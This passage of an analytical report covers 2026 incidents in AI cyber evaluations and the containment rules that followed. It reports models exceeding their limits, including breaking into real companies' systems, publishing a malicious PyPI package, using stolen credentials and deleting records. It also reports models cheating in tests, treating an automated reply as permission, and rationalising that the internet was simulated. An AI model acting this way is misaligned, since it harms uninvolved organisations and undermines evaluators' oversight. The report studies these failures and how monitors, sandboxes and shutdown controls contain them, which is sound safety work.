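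It had reasons to look again. In April AISI had reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was. And on 21 July AISI published a finding that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 12.6%. If that rate carried over to the new test, and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs would include an attempt to cheat was

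$$1-(1-0.126)^{35} \approx 0.99.$$

Much of that cheating would have stayed inside the practice network and harmed nobody. But AISI could be almost certain that some agent would break the rules, and it had given every agent open internet access.

The case for open access was also fairly weak. AISI was comparing two practice networks, and it has not described any release decision that depended on the result. It may have wanted to keep its earlier settings because changing them would have made the old and new results harder to compare. But AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access.

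The simple model at the start of this report has a similar blind spot, because test harm there depends on effort and containment but not on how capable the model is. Suppose that the expected harm from open access is $h_0$ when an evaluator approves it and doubles every $T$ months as models improve, while the access stays worth $B$ to the test. The approval is then out of date after

$$t = T\log_2\frac{B}{h_0}$$

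months. With invented values of 4 months for $T$, 8 for $B$ and 1 for $h_0$, it lasts only a year, although the benefit was eight times the harm at the start.

AISI has seen the length of cyber tasks that models can complete double roughly every few months. The harm from testing probably doesn't rise as smoothly. It may stay close to zero while models are too weak to deceive anyone, then jump when one can. This is a reason to approve internet access separately for each new model instead of reviewing it on a fixed date.

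### The pause and the redesign

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency.

AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, which evaluators now have to justify instead of getting by default. It had introduced live monitoring, which it had said should be able to flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens. It had also reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. In August it had promised to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, to limit in advance what such a model could do, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended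 route.

These changes address the causes well. Live monitoring could have cut the agents' three days to minutes, and checking the tasks should prevent prompts that seem to leave no permitted solution. The pause lasted about two months, which is a long time when a new model can come out every few weeks.

AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation activity that week and called the changes the first phase of the work. Its tests also depend on developers' willingness to share their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a September letter in which AISI wrote that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

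In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still settling the scope. By mid-November AISI had published its own study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack, but its list of publications included no review by METR. An outside review matters because AISI is investigating its own decision to leave the internet open. AISI had also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, which could show whether July was the first time.

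### What a test loses offline

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could get tools, but nearly all the trouble came when the agents used it to create accounts, post messages and send files. An evaluator could keep most of the benefit by supplying common tools in advance or by allowing downloads only from approved sources. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents can use a download service to get out of the test environment, so evaluators need to monitor even limited access.

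It is unclear how much ability such limits would hide. Browsing rarely helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's cyber tests, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model. Evaluators could roughly estimate the loss by testing older models, for which open access is still fairly safe, on the same practice network with and without internet access. However, newer models may make better use of the internet.

Other people are harder to replace in a test than tools. Real attackers trick employees and go through outside suppliers, so an evaluator who rules out these methods measures only part of what an attacker could do with the model. But allowing them on the live internet lets the model attack strangers. The safe alternative is to have consenting people play the targets, as ARC did, or to simulate them.

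Since the redesign, AISI has shown that an offline test can still be very demanding. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a practice network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. The network took five months to build, and its designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, with the internet off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026), AISI had the cyber safeguards switched off and separately monitored the models to keep them within the test.

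The test still took substantial resources offline. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models also built their own tools, which suggests that being able to download tools may matter less for the strongest models.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, because a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human partner could improve their results. But the results don't show that real companies are at least this easy to break into. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The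 network also had no cloud services or real users, which could make a real network harder or easier to attack.

Another set-up mistake, an error in a router, gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI's new checks missed the error, but because the internet was off, it affected only the measurement. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation inside the network and to test models starting outside the network separately from those starting inside it.

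### The September simulation

Zero Energy measures skill, but AISI also needs to know whether a model will go beyond its instructions. It learned this on the live internet, to the detriment of people uninvolved in its tests. In September, AISI published a test of the same kind of behaviour on a simulated internet. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, again without cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed an unauthorised attack on targets outside the test after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts.

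Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. As in July, the attacks included inventing identities to deceive developers, but this time the developers were simulated.

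A contained test also lets evaluators change one condition and run it again. AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. This makes it less likely that a clearer prompt would have been enough in July. Clear instructions are still worth giving, but evaluators can't rely on them to contain a model.

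Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the 29.2% may overstate how often Astra would attack under real supervision. AISI could check this by changing the automated reply to a refusal.

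The rate also combines willingness with skill, because a run counts only if the model finishes the attack. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it couldn't finish. But AISI reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The result also depends on the simulated reviewers, who could be easier to fool than the maintainer who refused the code in July.

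The result seems to contradict OpenAI's report that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but both could be right. OpenAI bases its assessment partly on a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and it also found fewer potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work. A model may behave better in ordinary work and still be more likely to attack outsiders when it has a hacking task, a record of failure and no classifiers. Evaluators deciding how tightly to contain a model in a cyber test should give AISI's result more weight, because its conditions are closer to theirs.

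AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. It may attack more freely if it thinks nobody is real, or hold back if it suspects its conduct is being tested. AISI says only that its transcript review and earlier incidents make it "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

AISI thinks it can scale up this approach of building new tests from past incidents. But it also says evaluators need to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and that how to do this is still an open question. In July, it hadn't anticipated that agents would use the internet to target real people, so it would have had little reason to build simulated people.

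## Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the cost of stopping

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total. The test machines had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to escape from anything to reach it.

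Irregular, the security company that had studied token budgets with AISI, supplied the test environments. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets, and the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products, but the models were not helpful-only.

### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious effects, in four runs of one test. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it didn't stop. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records.

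Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

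The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. This may have been luck, since Anthropic found that the model usually carried on when restarted from earlier points in the run.

Nobody had traced these incidents to Anthropic's tests, although the earliest dated from April. PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

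### The fourth incident and a changed explanation

In September Anthropic disclosed another incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The review found the four known incidents and no others as bad.

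Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed everything was simulated. By September it thought it had trusted those statements too much. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

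The open connection made the harm possible, but it doesn't fully explain why the models caused it. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

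METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much better than those METR got for the OpenAI inquiry. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. It is unclear whether METR has finished investigating the incidents, so most of what is known about their causes still comes from Anthropic.

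### One testing company and four developers

OpenAI said on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet during an Irregular test. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real site, then operated it using credentials it had found. Irregular had told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July and hadn't identified any effect beyond the site's own data.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 6 August. In a statement quoted by The News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let a model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta didn't name the model, but unnamed sources quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it had changed the other company's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI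 to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective.

Google said nothing publicly until September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google then confirmed the report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model got into the others using login details it found in public. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular had told Google in late July, and that Google chose not to publish because it saw no damage. Google said the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is poor because companies with bug bounties invite people to look for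 weaknesses.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to access a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed the real domain. Irregular therefore argues that its customers' disclosures aren't materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says its three July incidents each came from a different scenario. Irregular also says it waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but it published in August, before Google had confirmed anything.

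The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He seems right, since each organisation a model broke into suffered its own intrusion. Irregular gave no total, and nobody can get one by adding up the developers' figures, because several models may have attacked the same site.

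### Testing on a false premise

AISI knew that its agents had internet access and misjudged the risk. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox. In the Irregular tests, by contrast, the evaluators believed the model was contained, and they chose how hard to push on that basis. It is reasonable to switch off classifiers and let a model work on an attack for 10 to 34 hours, as in Anthropic's four incidents, if the model can't reach anyone. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

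The invented numbers from the start of this report can show what such a mistake costs. A heavy test had a total expected loss of 6.5 with good containment and 20 without it. If $f$ is the chance that containment has failed without anyone noticing, the expected loss from a heavy test is

$$6.5 + 13.5f,$$

and from a medium test it is $15.2 + 1.8f$. The heavy test is better unless $f$ is above about 74%. So some doubt about the sandbox isn't a good reason to test more lightly, but it is a good reason to check the sandbox. If the chance of a fault is one in ten, a check that always finds it is worth up to 1.35, and checking whether a machine can reach the internet is probably cheap. The numbers may also understate the harm from an undetected fault, because evaluators who think the agents are sealed in have little reason to watch them live.

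The prompt also stated the false premise that the models had no internet access, which gave them some reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", so that they still apply if the set-up is wrong. It thinks a clear statement of what was in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That may be too optimistic about Mythos 5, given how it behaved in the replays.

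### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the difference is very weak evidence of whose tests were more dangerous.

The biggest problem with comparing the two rates is that all of AISI's agents had open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained it and hasn't said how many did. If only about 73 of Anthropic's runs had the same access as AISI's, the two rates would be equal.

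The two organisations also counted different things. AISI included actions such as registering accounts with outside services, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. AISI used one difficult task, with some faulty prompts, while Anthropic's runs came from many evaluations. The mix of models matters too, because Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of AISI's 10 runs, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of its 141,006 runs used that model. The January incident can't simply be added to Anthropic's six, because it came from transcripts outside those 141,006 runs.

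Irregular says these incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This makes them hard to find by reading a sample of transcripts, but one may well occur during testing because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of including at least one incident.

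### What the halt cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of internet access. It restarted the internal ones after what it calls a brief pause. On 31 August it announced that external tests of unreleased models had also resumed. It didn't say when, but the external halt can't have lasted more than 39 days. Reuters reports that this halt lasted "several weeks", though Anthropic's post uses that phrase only for a pause in some of its training.

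Anthropic hasn't published a list of the tests it missed or postponed. It uses outside partners for an independent view of its models and for more varied scenarios than it could build alone. The affected Irregular tests measured whether a model could plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The halt therefore probably left a gap in outside evidence about long attacks by new models. AISI's results suggest that long attacks are also where light tests miss the most.

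Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the halt whether it released any models without the usual external cyber tests or held any back to wait for them. The halt may have affected Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are both newer than the models in the incidents.

Whether a release waits for the tests matters a lot for judging the decision to stop. If it waits, the main downside is delay. If it goes ahead on lighter tests, the developer has traded a risk to outsiders during testing for a risk to everyone afterwards. In the same invented example, replacing a heavy test with a medium one reduces the expected loss from 20 to 17 while containment is broken, but raises it from 6.5 to 15.2 once containment works. Stopping at once was therefore sensible, but continuing the halt long after the repairs would have had serious downsides. A developer that can't wait can also take the precautionary route,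 as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

Going to another tester is harder. Irregular had paused the tests involved in OpenAI's incident, and AISI had paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Irregular, METR and Apollo Research are among the few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular during the investigation. With so few testers, one company's mistake can affect several developers' models and then interrupt the testing of all of them.

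The halt led Anthropic to build a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used in its internal tests, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system. Without the halt, Anthropic might have found these faults later, when it was running more capable models.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules when they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests run offline by default, and testers have to verify this before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the run live. They should also have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic will consider exceptions for tests that need internet access, which Irregular says is sometimes critical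 for realism.

These checks take time, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If developers keep to the same release dates, testers will have less time to test the model.

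## Rules on effort and containment

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers deal mainly with containment. Older rules on dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers must still follow, mostly address under-elicitation. Governments and companies wrote many of the containment rules only after the 2026 cyber tests in which several developers' models broke into real organisations' systems. Different people wrote the two sets of rules to prevent different mistakes, so it isn't obvious that one test can satisfy both.

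### The European rule on effort

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to meet this duty.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise under-elicitation and the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The suggested techniques include more computing power during the test, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning and prompting. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation ability of the attackers in the scenario they are testing. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it the same tools.

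The effort required by the duty to match attackers depends on the scenario. Matching an amateur who uses a public product may take only good prompts and many attempts, while matching a state that has stolen the model could take months of reinforcement learning by specialists. The duty is slightly weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse, which requires evaluators to be better than attackers. The code partly makes up for this by requiring a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvements in the model's abilities, but it doesn't set the size of the margin.

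Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty in the Act is binding and has applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, and a company that hasn't signed must show it another way. A developer that tests with a tiny token budget doesn't automatically break the law, but it would have trouble explaining why its method was state of the art.

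OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI keeps this document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements these policies share. Companies say they intend to test "in a way that does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". They differ in how they describe the attacker and how specific they are about methods.

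In the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to approximating what the attacker in its threat model could get the AI model to do. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and adjusts its effort to the access outsiders will have. If it plans to publish the weights, for example, it should fine-tune the model, as it did with gpt-oss. It treats any single result as a lower bound.

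Anthropic's 2025 policy started from the stricter assumption that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Evaluators therefore had to consider fine-tuning by a realistic attacker even for a closed model. The policy also required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and avoiding refusals. Anthropic replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

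Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. The company aims to give models suitable scaffolding and relies on early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a capability threshold. If progress is fast, it can test more often or lower the alert level. This approach depends more on the safety margin and less on the effort put into any one test, so it works only if the company knows roughly how large the elicitation gap is.

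OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already connects effort with containment. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A test that shows a model is Critical therefore changes how OpenAI has to contain the next test. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

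### The American practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). They call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

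The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term includes cases where an agent exploits a weakness left by human error, such as a badly configured sandbox, but not cases where it follows an attacker's hidden instructions. The agencies also define near-misses, such as an escape attempt that the sandbox only just stopped.

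Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need, use infrastructure for a single task where possible, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. They should also assess the risks, and senior leaders must be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts. Operators can save time by using one assessment for several runs, but they could then repeat AISI's mistake of relying on an old judgement about internet access, so a new assessment for each new model would be safer.

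During the test, operators should monitor the model, its scaffolding, the machine it runs on and the network, and make sure agents can't interfere with the monitors or their logs. They should place "canaries", which reveal when an agent has gained access it shouldn't have. If an agent goes beyond what it's allowed to do, the system should stop that run automatically and pause similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

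After an incident, operators should rebuild their systems from verified versions, then confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. National Law Review suggests replaying the incident as one way to check whether the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders then decide whether to resume. These practices would have made a big difference in OpenAI's July tests. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a run, and cyber tests later resumed before the responsible leaders understood what had happened.

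The agencies also want humans, and models from a different family, to check an investigation's findings. The METR and Redwood inquiry relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, so it would not have met that standard.

Another of the practices, keeping the model's weights for as long as an investigation needs them, is harder to combine with aggressive elicitation. A developer that has trained a model to be good at attacks would normally want to delete it soon after the test, but if an incident occurs, the developer has to keep the model and protect it from theft for longer. Encrypting the model, as OpenAI did with its research model in July, is a reasonable compromise.

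### Britain and Australia

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by AISI on 12 October, sets out AISI's view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how AISI will work with industry to develop them. AISI has also built tools relevant to containment, including SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark released in March that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

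The same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI, the NCSC and a government department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers also want to amend a cyber security bill to cover reports of serious incidents and near misses. Many details are undecided, including who would have to report. The plans deal more with what happens during and after an incident than with who can start, stop or restart a test. The clearest rules for AISI's own tests are still those it adopted in October, which require evaluators to justify internet access and allow live monitoring to block an agent's actions.

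Australia's guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, is more directly about evaluations. It covers cyber tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which evaluators have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards to find the full extent of its abilities. Under the guidance, organisations should work out before testing how an agent could misuse its tools and access, limit its permissions, and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. They should also rehearse an emergency shutdown.

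People should oversee a test while it runs, and operators must be able to isolate the systems or stop the test. Afterwards, organisations should fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons to later tests. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such testing. Under the guidance, organisations should also avoid relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. This fits AISI's finding that Astra still sometimes attacked simulated outsiders after receiving clearer instructions.

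### OpenAI's practice in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes controls at three stages: research, use by the company's employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models inside sandboxes and virtual machines, on a cluster with no connection to the internet. It tells teams of its strongest models to try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a sensible way to test containment, though an attempt that succeeds can cause harm. The US agencies recommend using AI for such tests only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

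OpenAI had a recent reason to test its network limits. On 20 September, after the company had already tightened its research systems, a model in training got limited internet access through a fault in the settings of DNS, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI can now halt the output of research runs within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

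The automatic stop matters because human decisions can take much longer than 35 seconds. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the two steps could take an hour. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems in the about one hour it was available.

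The monitoring requires fairly little extra computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Moving tests to more secure systems takes more time. In August, a significant number of Astra's training and test runs were still waiting for upgrades.

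OpenAI thinks developers should also have to document why frontier training is safe before they restart or continue it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured arguments, supported by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI presents this as a goal, because nobody can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

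### One test under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a skilled criminal group could use its new model to take over a company's network. To match such a group, evaluators switch off the classifiers, use a version that doesn't refuse, and give it a good scaffold. They allow 50 million tokens per run and many attempts on a practice network. Criminals have internet access, so the model should ideally have it too.

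| Setting | What a thorough test would use | After adding the containment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and refusals | Off | Still off, with live monitoring of the agent |
| Reasoning budget | 50 million tokens | The same, but a monitor can end the run early |
| Internet | Open | Approved destinations through a monitored gateway, or none |
| Tools | Anything the agent can download | Supplied in advance or from approved sources |
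| Machines and credentials | Whatever is convenient | Single-use machines and short-lived credentials |
| Approval | The evaluation team | Senior leaders, after a risk assessment |

The first two rows show that the sets conflict less than one might expect. The Australian guidance explicitly covers tests with safeguards disabled, and the US practices particularly target unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Evaluators can therefore keep the classifiers off and use large budgets if they control what the agent can reach.

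Alan Chan of the research group GovAI said that running models with cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though Chan didn't name a specific case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). But a cyber test with the safeguard classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers. Monitoring for actions outside the practice network is a better safeguard during these tests because it can ignore the attacks that the evaluators asked for.

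Single-use machines may also improve the measurement. In OpenAI's July tests, agents used a shared service to cooperate, so repeated attempts were no longer independent. Separate machines would have made cooperation much harder. Evaluators can still test what a team of agents could do by putting several in one isolated environment.

The main loss is open internet access. Under the US practices, evaluators could let the agent use particular sites, such as one with software documentation, but OpenAI's research cluster doesn't allow even that. An offline test therefore can't fully match a criminal group's access to information. It can still match the group's skill at elicitation, which the European duty is mainly about, if the evaluators supply the tools and reference material that the group would use.

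This loss matters only if the model fails. If it takes over the practice network offline, it could very probably do so with internet access too, so the developer doesn't need to test it online. AISI's Zero Energy results are of this kind. If the model fails offline, it may have lacked information it could easily have found online. The developer should therefore run the offline test first and consider allowing a narrow list of approved sites only after a failure that could affect the release. Instead of allowing those sites, it can assume that the model might succeed and add safeguards.

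Automatic shutdown causes a less obvious problem, because false alarms interrupt long runs more often than short ones. If there is a chance $a$ of a false alarm during each million tokens, and it stays constant, the share of runs of $n$ million tokens that false alarms interrupt is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If $a$ were 0.2%, an invented figure, false alarms would interrupt about 0.5% of runs of 2.5 million tokens but almost 10% of runs of 50 million. In METR's terms, these interruptions are spurious failures. If evaluators count them against the model, they will understate its ability most on long attacks, where light tests already miss the most. They should let a run continue once they have cleared the alarm, or repeat the run.

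The containment rules, which are voluntary, also prohibit the agent from attacking or deceiving anyone outside the test, keeping access to a machine after its task has ended, or running copies of itself without monitoring. A real attacker's agent could do all of these. Evaluators can simulate the outside targets, and they can test copying with a harmless program, as ARC did in 2023. But they can't show how the model would perform against real employees or a real security team unless those people agree to take part.

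### How much effort is enough

None of these provisions sets a minimum number of tokens, attempts or hours of fine-tuning. This is partly sensible because any minimum would soon be out of date. A limit of 500,000 tokens was enough for METR's agents in 2024 but would be far too low now.

But a standard like "state of the art" depends on what other evaluators do. If every developer tests with a small budget, a small budget may count as state of the art. The duty to match attackers avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide how rich and patient the attacker is.

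AISI's open-source tool optstop uses statistics to keep running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stop where they are precise or stable enough. This avoids wasting money on repeats, but a precise result can still be far too low if the token budget is small. To check whether it is too low, evaluators have to change the settings, not just repeat the test.

These provisions also don't explain how to weigh the harm a test could cause against the harm of missing a capability. The US agencies come closest, since senior leaders have to accept the risk before a run starts. But a leader who considers only the risk of running the test will tend to approve a light one, even when the expected loss from missed dangers is much larger. Considering only missed dangers favours heavy testing, even when poor containment makes medium testing the better choice.

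A simple improvement would be to give the person who approves a test both estimates and the decision that the result could change. The estimates would be rough, but they would at least help identify tests that are risky and can't affect any decision. Company leaders have a commercial reason to prefer a light test, because a bad result can delay a release. The US practices recommend that independent outside auditors assess the controls, monitoring and incident detection. Somebody independent should also check whether the elicitation effort was high enough.

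MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST, a US agency, plans to update its main guidance on incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to ask organisations that build and test agents on long tasks to discuss the problems they encounter. This work is about handling incidents, so for now each developer will probably continue to decide for itself how hard to test.
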